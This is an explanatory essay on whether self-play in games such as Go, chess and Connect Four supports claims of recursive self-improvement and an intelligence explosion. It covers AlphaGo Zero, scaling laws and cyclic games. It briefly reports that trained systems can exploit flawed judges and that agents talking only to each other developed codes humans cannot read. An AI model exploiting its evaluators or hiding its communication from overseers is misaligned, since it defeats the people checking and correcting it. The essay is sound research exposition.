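# What Self-Play Shows About the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement

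## What are self-play and recursive self-improvement?

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which the system produces its own opponents or problems. A chess program that learns from thousands of games against a copy of itself uses self-play, and so does a mathematics program that makes up exercises and then attempts them. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems continue the work. People often connect the two. Self-play took programs for Go and other games past the best human players with little or no help from human examples, and some conclude that an AI free to train itself on any subject could improve without limit. Whether games support that conclusion depends on what gets better in each process.

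### The vocabulary of training

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to a high reward more likely.

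In chess or Go, the reward is easy to define because one side's win is the other's loss. Game theorists call these games zero-sum because the payoffs, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, always add up to zero. Go is also a closed domain, meaning that its rules, legal moves and test of victory are fixed before play begins, and a computer can work out all of them.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, which lets it answer questions and write programs or proofs. Its answers don't come with scores, so anyone who wants to train it by reinforcement learning must supply a way to score them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "evaluator" for anything that turns a piece of work into a quality signal, and sorts evaluators by how far they can be trusted. A verifier is an evaluator whose verdicts carry a guarantee.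 For example, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A judge is a learned substitute without that guarantee, such as a second language model that grades essays. Judges make mistakes, and a system in training can learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Two forms of self-play

In the older, symmetric form of self-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself. The games are used as training data to update the policy, which then plays the next round. The advantage is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game, and the reward would give almost no information about which moves were less bad. The method goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) still treated its use with language models as an open question, and points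 out that agents left to communicate only with each other have ended up using codes no human can read.

In asymmetric self-play, a proposer makes up problems and a solver tries to solve them. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adopts a version from robotics in which the proposer gets a reward when the solver fails and the solver gets one when it succeeds. Taken literally, that rule rewards the proposer for impossible problems, so other designs reward problems at the edge of the solver's ability. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for mathematical proofs. A problem scores zero if the solver never solves it or if it is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. Any other problem scores 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts scores 0.75. That score is then multiplied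 by a separate mark for the problem's quality.

The asymmetric form matters most for claims about general agents. A Go opponent can only present more Go, whereas a proposer that writes in ordinary language or code could in principle set a problem about anything. Bailey and colleagues write of self-play learners that "in principle, nothing bounds their learning", but immediately add that existing methods for language models plateau in long training runs.

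### From Good's argument to the present definitions

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

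The argument assumes that the process repeats, a step that Good leaves unstated and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out. The first machine builds a second that is also better at building machines, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's premises don't specify how large each gain is. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain, however many generations followed.

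Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) took as its default scenario a single "seed" AI, built to improve itself, that becomes superintelligent. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) explained the mechanism with an example. An AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, which looks like an ordinary programming task. If the AI's own memory runs on the older algorithm, it can install the new one and bring a better mind to its next task.

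Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the owner has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total grows in a straight line, *y* = *m*·*t*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is the time in years. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the investment grows in proportion to its current value, d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, where *m* is now the interest rate. This produces the exponential curve of compound interest. Yudkowsky used these equations to show what changes when output flows back into input, though he did not think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI.

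He forecast that such a loop "should either flatline or blow up", since only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, was one of his examples. When applied to its own code, it gains speed once, perhaps 50 per cent, and never again. Another was EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb. It made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. Both of the actual machines in his argument flatlined, so the case for blowing up rests on extrapolation from biological evolution and human history, plus the claim that the two machines failed because they were far weaker than the people who wrote them.

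Current authors use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) defines it much as Good would have, as an AI designing a better AI that designs a better one still. But he reports that a working group of specialists soon found they had to settle what they meant, including whether the term applies when humans still do some of the steps and AI speeds up the whole process, which he notes already seems to be happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts such cases, as well as loops whose gains quickly die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a cycle in which each round of improvements adds to the capacity for further improvement, which doesn't require any single program to rewrite its own code.

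Conitzer also ran a small experiment. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The AI did both with almost no guidance, though the resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it. The experiment shows that an AI can carry out the steps of AI development, but not that it can produce a better successor. Conitzer had limited computing power, so his test is a poor guide to what a large laboratory could do.

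Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, without a fixed external standard. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement, although they acknowledge that work inside the leading companies is visible only as far as the companies publish it. Self-play at Go is bounded because the rules determine the winner however strong the players become. Training a solver against a proof checker is also bounded, even if the proposer keeps inventing new theorems.

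The distinction they draw does not quite settle how far a system can improve. They describe bounded refinement as convergent, but a system with a fixed evaluator can still have a lot of room to improve, and one that rewrites its own criteria may keep changing without getting better at anything. Whether each gain makes the next one easier is a separate question from who sets the standard.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

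The best-known attempt to draw a lesson about general AI from self-play dates from October 2017. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had just reached superhuman strength after three days of self-play, without learning from human games. The result bore on a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for one AI system surpassing everything around it within weeks or hours.

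Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he recalled Hanson's position, powerful AI would need large stores of accumulated knowledge and many special-purpose parts, a market of firms would supply them, and no single laboratory could pull far ahead. AlphaGo Zero seemed to need none of that. It played better than its predecessors without using centuries of human Go theory, and its design was simpler, with one network instead of two and no hand-crafted features. Go programs had also gone from no threat to professionals to far beyond them in about two years. Yudkowsky acknowledged that none of this involved self-improvement in his sense, but he argued that a better and simpler architecture could by itself produce something that looks like foom.

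He anticipated the obvious objection that self-play is possible in Go because Go is a closed system. He replied that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. To maintain the objection, someone would now have to claim that the real world contains a great many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a mind that can cover centuries of human learning in three days, and that AI cannot quickly acquire them from people. His reply shows that a closed domain can be hard, but not whether self-play would work as well in other domains, because few real tasks resemble Go in letting a computer easily play out and score millions of attempts.

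Hanson answered within days. He accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He argued that computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity, so architecture matters less than a mass of detail. The best evidence would therefore come from systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain, while a strong but narrow system would be weak evidence either way. An earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, gives the economic reasoning behind this view, which is that big jumps in innovation are rare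 and most of the value comes from many small innovations that people find through detailed practice.

If Yudkowsky is right, later systems should handle more kinds of task without growing more complicated, knowledge gathered by humans should matter less, and one laboratory could get far ahead of the others. If Hanson is right, systems should grow more complicated as they handle more kinds of task, this progress should come from many contributors, and a large advance in one domain should barely raise the average across all domains.

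Later developments supported Yudkowsky's view on simplicity. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post some years later, observed that much of it applied equally to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a plain, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power beat more specialised programs. Later developments supported him less on human knowledge, since language models got their breadth from an enormous body of human writing, while AlphaGo Zero had done without such human data.

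The exchange was about the speed and breadth of progress, and it supports fewer conclusions about recursion than people sometimes draw from it. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay distinguishes a cycle, in which a process's output becomes its next input, from recursion, in which a system works on its own cognitive algorithms. AlphaGo Zero's training was a cycle. Each stronger network made a stronger opponent and so produced better games to learn from, but the learning rule, network design and chips stayed as the engineers had made them. Being superhuman at Go does not help a program design Go programs. Inferring recursive self-improvement from self-play requires the further premise that the skills self-play builds include the skill of building AI.

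### Two hypotheses

Self-play in a general agent might bring domain-bounded improvement, meaning gains that stay within one kind of task and level off. If so, the agent's learning curve would flatten even as it received more computing power, its skills would not carry over to neighbouring tasks, and progress would resume only when people supplied new problems or a better verifier. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) offers some support. Of the 45 self-improving systems it surveyed, 69 per cent guided their improvement with a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The procedure doing the improving was almost always a fixed program that the system did not improve. However, researchers choose such targets partly because they are easy to use, so the figure reflects what people have built more than what is possible.

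*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a similar argument. It says that models have improved at code because code is checkable, and that this does not mean they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. But writing code is a large part of AI research, so a gain confined to code could still speed up the work that produces the next system. Such a speedup need not lead to further gains, however. The compiler that optimises itself runs faster as a result, but it gains only once.

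The rival hypothesis is compounding improvement, in which each gain makes the next one faster or cheaper. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, lists what this would require: models that keep producing better models, larger gains from each new generation, and no build-up of friction. It predicts that friction will instead keep progress closer to linear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) names quantities that an observer could try to measure, including how much a stronger AI raises the productivity of further AI research, how long that benefit takes to arrive, and how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

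Faster progress alone would not show that recursive self-improvement is happening, because companies also add staff and chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a rising share of research done by AI would not show it either, since that share can grow without any sustained feedback. Stronger evidence would come from holding people and computing power constant and testing whether the improved system finds the next improvement sooner than its predecessor would have.

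## Why does self-play pass human skill in games, and why does progress slow?

Board games come close to allowing that test. Once a training run starts, nobody rewrites the program, and researchers can measure how much computing power it uses and how well it plays. The program usually improves quickly at first, sometimes past the best human players, and then more slowly.

The pattern is older than AlphaGo Zero. After Samuel's checkers program, the best-known forerunner was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the network started with random moves, was given only the raw board, and taught itself to play at a strong intermediate level. When Tesauro added hand-crafted features, which measure aspects of a position that experts consider important, it came very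 close to the level of the best humans. According to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*, a version with those features stopped improving after about 1.5 million games against itself.

### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero did not use the hand-crafted features. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network with two outputs. For any position, it gives *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

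Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The search runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U* at every step. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus that rises with the probability the network assigns to the move and shrinks as more simulations try it, so the search also explores promising moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in *Q* for each move along the path.

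The visit counts for each move give a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than *p* does. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) illustrates why. The network may give a high probability to a move that wins a pawn, but the search then finds a dangerous reply and spends more of its visits on a safer move.

The program plays the game out in this way, and the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

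*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large (*c* sets how strongly). The network therefore learns to guess immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. In the next round the search starts from those better guesses and so finds better moves still. As a safeguard, each new version plays 400 games against the current best and takes over the production of training games only if it wins more than 55 per cent.

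AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games. The team rated the programs on the Elo scale, which chess federations use for human players. A player rated *r*₁ has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400)) against a player rated *r*₂, so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. After the second run, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a related program that also used human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

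A side experiment helps explain how AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players. The team trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. Instead of learning to match human play, AlphaGo Zero's network learns to match the results of its own search, which get better whenever the network improves. The search also remains much stronger than the network alone, which had an Elo rating of only 3,055 without any lookahead. If the search stopped finding better moves than the network, the network would have little left to learn from it.

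The result did not depend on DeepMind's software. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation, won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi and passed human level in both within 24 hours.

### What the game supplies free of charge

Tesauro's 1995 article *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* identified most of the features that make board games convenient: the inputs and the measure of success are clear-cut, and a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the outcome. AlphaGo Zero relied on all of these. Exact rules let it look ahead without error, the final score correctly identified the winner, and simulating a game took little enough computation that it could play millions. Because it played itself, its opponent matched its strength.

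Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they supplied: the rules, the scoring, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important. In training they used a stricter scoring system than the usual human ones, which are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their territory.

These supplies have become very cheap. Braun trained a chess program from random play in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent for the final run. The program played 3.25 million games and reached 3,251 Elo with deep search, on a scale tied to the chess engine Stockfish 13.

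Self-play depends on accurate scores, as one of Braun's earlier attempts shows. To save computing power, that version cut off very long games, used a quick search to estimate who was winning, and left many late positions out of training. The program then got little practice at finishing won games, so more games hit the limit and more of the training data rested on poor estimates, and the cycle that normally improves play amplified the error. At the worst point, between 27 and 32 per cent of games hit the limit, and more than a third of new training positions carried an estimated result. The program recovered after Braun restored the endgames and used a full search at the cut-off, though he changed several other things at the same time.

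Direct play also protects against misleading measures of progress. Braun promoted a larger network because its training error was lower, but it turned out to be about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced. From then on, he promoted networks only if they did well in matches.

### Perfect play and network size

The simplest reason for a curve to flatten is that the agent already plays almost perfectly and has little left to learn. Researchers can check this in small games that other programs play perfectly. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four. The agents' ratings rose steadily with network size, then leveled off within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found the same in Hex, where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board.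 On boards up to 9×9, his best agents matched a program that plays perfectly.

Nobody has such a solver for chess or Go. Both games are finite, so a ceiling exists, but it may be far above any current program. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says performance in such games may be unbounded, depending on the game and how easily it ends in a draw.

A run can also level off well below perfect play because the network is too small to learn more from the games. Neumann and Gros measured how playing strength, γ, depends on network size. A player of strength γ₁ has an expected score of γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) against a player of strength γ₂. For agents trained until they stopped improving, γ grew as *N*^0.88 in Connect Four and *N*^0.87 in Pentago, where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network. A network twice the size of its opponent would therefore score about 65 per cent.

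Neumann and Gros also worked out the best network size for a given amount of training compute, *C*, and found that it grows as *C*^0.62 in one game and *C*^0.63 in the other. If the same rule holds for Go and chess, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small. Both programs' training curves end in a long, almost flat tail, which is what an undersized network would produce. Neumann and Gros caution that the games and the network designs differ a good deal, so this is only a plausible reading.

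A larger network does not always raise the plateau, however. In a follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. Beyond a certain size, the networks played worse. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with different settings did better. The likely cause is that players of both games keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become very common in the training data. The largest Oware network first learned the openings and later partly forgot them, while it kept improving at endings. This made it weaker overall, because search can solve most endings with little help from the network, and openings decide more games. Braun's enlarged chess network regained the strength of the smaller one but had not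 passed it when the run ended.

### What the next gain costs

Even when the ceiling is far away and the network is the right size, progress slows relative to the resources used, because each further gain takes more resources than the last. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points. Neumann and Gros found that playing strength, γ, grows as *C*^0.55 in their two games, where *C* is compute. Since Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, each tenfold increase in compute adds 220 points.

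An October 2026 Google DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, suggests that this is not unique to self-play. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two single-player video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. To get Elo ratings, they had pairs of agents play identical levels and counted the higher score as a win. The slopes were close to those for Connect Four.

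| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Compute needed for a 400-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | 6 times as much |
| Connect Four, Pentago | about 220 | 66 times as much |
| Starpilot | about 241 | 46 times as much |
| Craftax | about 224 | 61 times as much |

The last column is calculated from the slopes. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent, so the column shows roughly how many times more compute it takes to produce a version that decisively beats the one before. The next such version needs the same multiple again. In Connect Four, two such steps would take more than 4,000 times the original compute, if the game had room for them.

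Whether this counts as slowing down depends partly on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that when Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, playing strength grows as a power of compute. In Hex the exponent is about 1.3, so strength by that measure grows faster than compute. But the shape of the Elo line matters more here than the units. If better play reduced the compute needed for further improvement, the line should bend upwards as compute grows. In these experiments it runs straight and then flattens, so the benefits of the training cycle, which the line already includes, do not make it steeper.

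Jones offers a toy model that behaves similarly. Two players each draw as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the other's compute wins two thirds of the time, close to what Jones saw in Hex. He says the similarity may be a coincidence, but the model does show that steady gains of this kind can occur without the players getting better at improving, since neither learns to draw better numbers.

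Harder games also need more compute before self-play improves on random play. Each time Jones widened the Hex board by one cell, the first improvement over random play took four times as much compute, and perfect play took about seven times as much. Over the six steps from a 3×3 to a 9×9 board, the compute needed for perfect play therefore rises by a factor of more than 100,000.

Extra thinking time during play also has diminishing returns. Braun's program gained about 470 Elo when its search went from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move, about 190 from the next tenfold increase, and 137 from the one after that. Thinking time and training can partly replace each other. In Hex, ten times as much training cut the search needed during play by a factor of about fifteen.

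The straight-line trends may not hold at every scale. When Zheng and colleagues trained with a hundred times more compute than the runs they had fitted, agents in both games scored about 80 Elo below the forecast. The line may have begun to bend, or the settings they had predicted for the larger run may not have been the best ones. In Craftax, a smaller network also temporarily beat a larger one. Learning to enter a dungeon had made the agents stop fighting enemies. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single scaling law fits all environments.

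### When the rating stops registering progress

Sometimes a program keeps improving but its match results barely change. A program rated 800 Elo points above its opponent already scores 99 per cent, so another 400 points would change fewer than one result in a hundred. Matches against people therefore cannot show whether a superhuman program is still getting better.

Neumann and Gros ran into the same problem with weak agents. Their weakest Connect Four agent was nearly 1,200 points short of perfect play, which means about one win in a thousand games. Several agents never beat the solver, so the formula gave them a rating of minus infinity. They solved this by adding weakened copies of the solver, so every agent had opponents near its own level.

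Draws can also hide progress. If two strong players draw most of their games, the rating gap between them stays small even when one understands the game better. In Braun's match at the deepest search setting, 56 of the 100 games were draws. The measured rating also depends on the opponent. With 100 simulations per move, Braun's program rated 2,328 against one setting of Stockfish and 2,456 against another.

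A rising Elo rating is imperfect evidence of growing skill. Elo rates players relative to a particular pool of opponents and assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats the stronger of two opponents should also beat the weaker. Jones notes that Elo is uninformative for a game like rock-paper-scissors.

### Improving the player and improving the learner

No change to a program can raise the limit set by perfect play. The other causes of slowing progress depend on how people set up the network, the training and the measurement. A different learner might go further with the same game and compute.

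AlphaGo Zero's cycle improves the network's play but does not change how the network learns. The formula for *l*, the rule for choosing moves in the search and the 55 per cent threshold stay fixed. The one small exception was the search settings, which the team tuned with an automatic procedure, first using a network from a preliminary run and then, before the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run. Both times, the result of one run helped to set up the learner for the next, but people arranged the step.

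Changes to the learner can greatly increase its playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games, which separates the effect of design from the effect of more self-play. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo, and merging its two networks into one added around 600 more. DeepMind (2017) also credited the change of algorithm with making the system much more powerful and efficient. People found all of these improvements. At his plateau, Braun expects further training to add tens of Elo points, but he thinks closing the remaining gap of roughly 400 points to the top of his Stockfish scale would probably require a new recipe, such as a much larger network or more search during self-play.

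AlphaZero needed humans to supply the rules it used to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead learns its own model of how a game unfolds and searches inside that model. It matched or outperformed earlier systems at Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. But it still learned from the results of real games, and engineers still wrote its learning algorithm.

Other work has automated the design of part of the learning algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that searched for a complete update rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in an agent. The program developed the rule only on toy problems, yet agents that used it made real progress on Atari games. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes later efforts, including a learned version of the optimiser, the component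 that adjusts a network's numbers during training.

The strongest result so far is DiscoRL, from *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025). A second network sets the targets that the agent learns from, and training improves that network too. A researcher's summary, *Paper Notes* (2026), reports that the discovered learning rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on the Atari benchmark and also worked on sets of games not used to discover it. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

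DiscoRL is better evidence for recursive self-improvement than AlphaGo Zero because it improved a learning rule that was useful beyond the games used to discover it. But people designed the outer procedure that searched for the rule. For the gains to compound, the discovered rule would have to make that search faster or better. The published scores measure how well agents play after learning by the new rule, not whether the rule improves the search.

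## How can an agent keep beating its last version without getting better?

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner can beat its previous version every time and never improve. Suppose the first version always plays rock. A second version trained to beat it always plays paper, a third trained to beat the second always plays scissors, and a fourth trained to beat the third always plays rock, just like the first.

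AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent threshold for new networks would not prevent this, because every version in the sequence passes it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play assumes that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in a transitive game, where every player has a rating and the margin between two players is the difference between their ratings, so raising a player's rating helps it against every opponent. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings, and most games fall somewhere between the two.

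### Splitting a game into progress and cycles

Let *f*(*i*, *j*) be the average margin by which player *i* beats player *j*, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In a symmetric zero-sum game, *f*(*j*, *i*) = −*f*(*i*, *j*). Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The rating of player *i* is the mean of *f*(*i*, *j*) over all players *j*, including *i* itself. The transitive part of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest of the margin. Each player's cyclic margins add up to zero, so a cyclic gain against one opponent always comes with an equal total loss against the others.

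A training run might produce three versions of an agent. Version 2 beats version 1 by 0.6, which means winning four games in five if there are no draws. Version 3 also beats version 2 by 0.6, but only breaks even with version 1. Version 1's margins against versions 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −0.6 and 0, so its rating, the average, is −0.2. Version 2's margins are 0.6, 0 and −0.6, for a rating of 0. Version 3's are 0, 0.6 and 0, for a rating of 0.2.

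| Match | Margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 against 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 against 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Only 0.2 of each 0.6 margin is progress. The other 0.4 comes from a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which version 2 beats version 1, version 3 beats version 2, and version 1 beats version 3. Over two steps, version 3 has improved on version 1 by 0.4, but the cycle gives version 1 an advantage of 0.4 when they play each other, so the margin between them is zero.

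A developer who tested each version only against the previous one would overestimate the agent's progress. On the Elo scale, winning four games in five corresponds to a lead of 241 points. Two such steps add up to 482 points, which predicts that version 3 will score 94 per cent against version 1, but it actually scores 50 per cent. The developer couldn't detect this error from the two matches, and if training repeated the same cycle, ratings calculated this way would keep rising.

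Averaging over all opponents corrects much of this, but the result depends on who is in the pool. With only versions 1 and 2, the ratings would be −0.3 and 0.3, and the whole margin would count as progress. If the pool held all three versions plus a second copy of version 1, versions 2 and 3 would both have a rating of 0.15, and the step from version 2 to version 3 would count as no progress. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has tested yet. No finite set of matches can rule that out without further assumptions about the game.

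Some games have no transitive part. In the disc game, an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, each player is a point inside a circle. The margin of victory depends on each point's distance from the centre and the angle between the points. The best reply to any opponent is a point on the edge, a quarter turn further round. A learner that starts on the edge and always finds the best reply to its last version returns to its starting point after four steps.

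Such cycles often arise when players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker or the strategy game StarCraft. Balduzzi and colleagues compared four training methods on two games about dividing up limited resources, where cycles are strong. Plain self-play produced the weakest final agent. The other three methods trained against mixtures of earlier agents.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

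If a game has no best player, we need another definition of "getting better". Game theorists start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent. It sometimes has to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit any other pattern. In chess and Go, perfect play needs no randomness because both players see the whole board.

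Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the amount that the policy loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, give a formal version that covers all the players at once:

Exploitability(π) = Σᵢ [ *Gᵢ*(best reply to the others) − *Gᵢ*(π) ]

Here π is the full set of strategies and *Gᵢ* is player *i*'s average payoff. The sum is the total that players could gain by each switching to a best reply, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. When two players use the same policy in a symmetric zero-sum game, the sum is twice what one player would lose against a best reply.

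A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 by the single-player measure, because paper beats it every time. A policy that plays rock half the time and paper half the time loses 0.5 on average to an opponent who always plays paper. An equal mix of all three moves breaks even on average against any opponent. In the self-play sequence from rock to paper to scissors, every version has an exploitability of 1, even though wins against the previous version would suggest constant success.

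A learner can also get stuck in a cycle when a better strategy is available. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that earns 0.4 against each of the other three, which makes it the best strategy in the game. But paper earns 1 against rock, as scissors does against paper and rock does against scissors, so a learner that always chooses the best reply to its last version will never try the fourth move. An equal mix of rock, paper and scissors also looks unexploitable until an opponent plays the fourth move.

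Nobody can compute the best opponent against an agent in a game as large as Go. Researchers can train an opponent to look for the agent's weaknesses, and the agent is at least as exploitable as that opponent's results show. If the opponent finds no weakness, one may still exist.

### The spinning top hypothesis

Self-play worked in chess and Go, so cycles evidently do not stop every learner. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues suggest that cycles are most numerous at middling skill and rare at the highest levels. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because many styles work well against some opponents and badly against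 others. The top is narrow again because few styles hold up against very strong opponents.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people choose games with this shape. A game holds players' interest if practice makes them better and there are several styles to try, and rock-paper-scissors fails the first condition. If the hypothesis is right, a program that starts above the widest part will meet fewer cycles as it improves. They suggest that search, a suitable network design or imitation of human games can start a program high up, which would explain why some programs needed little protection against cycles.

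#### The communication argument

One part of the hypothesis rests on a theorem that very long cycles exist. The proof treats the moves of a game as a way to send messages. In many games, players can make a series of moves that leave both a win and a loss possible, and these moves can carry information. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits before either outcome becomes impossible.

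A player that can send *n* bits through its moves can identify itself as one of 2ⁿ strategies. Each strategy has its own number and a copy of the same table, which lists the result for every pair of numbers. In a game, each strategy first signals its number through its moves and reads its opponent's. Both then look up the result in the table and play to produce it, which may mean losing on purpose.

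The table can contain any results, as long as one player's win is the other's loss. So for any pattern of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ players (rounded down to a whole number), the game contains strategies that produce it. One such pattern is a cycle that runs through all of these strategies.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, each player can send 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues split the board in half and let each player fill its own side. The order in which a player fills its 180 points can encode log₂(180!) bits, or more than 1,000. Either player can still win or lose afterwards, because the rules allow resignation. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In ten minutes of a modern video game, players could exchange at least 36,000 bits through tiny movements.

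These figures are lower bounds. Rock-paper-scissors allows no messages, because the first move settles the result, and it still has a cycle of three.

The theorem shows that Go contains enormous cycles, but not that a learner will run into them. The proof uses very strange strategies, in which the players place stones to encode numbers and then one player resigns. Czarnecki and colleagues say that people are unlikely to play like this, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary self-play would lead to it either.

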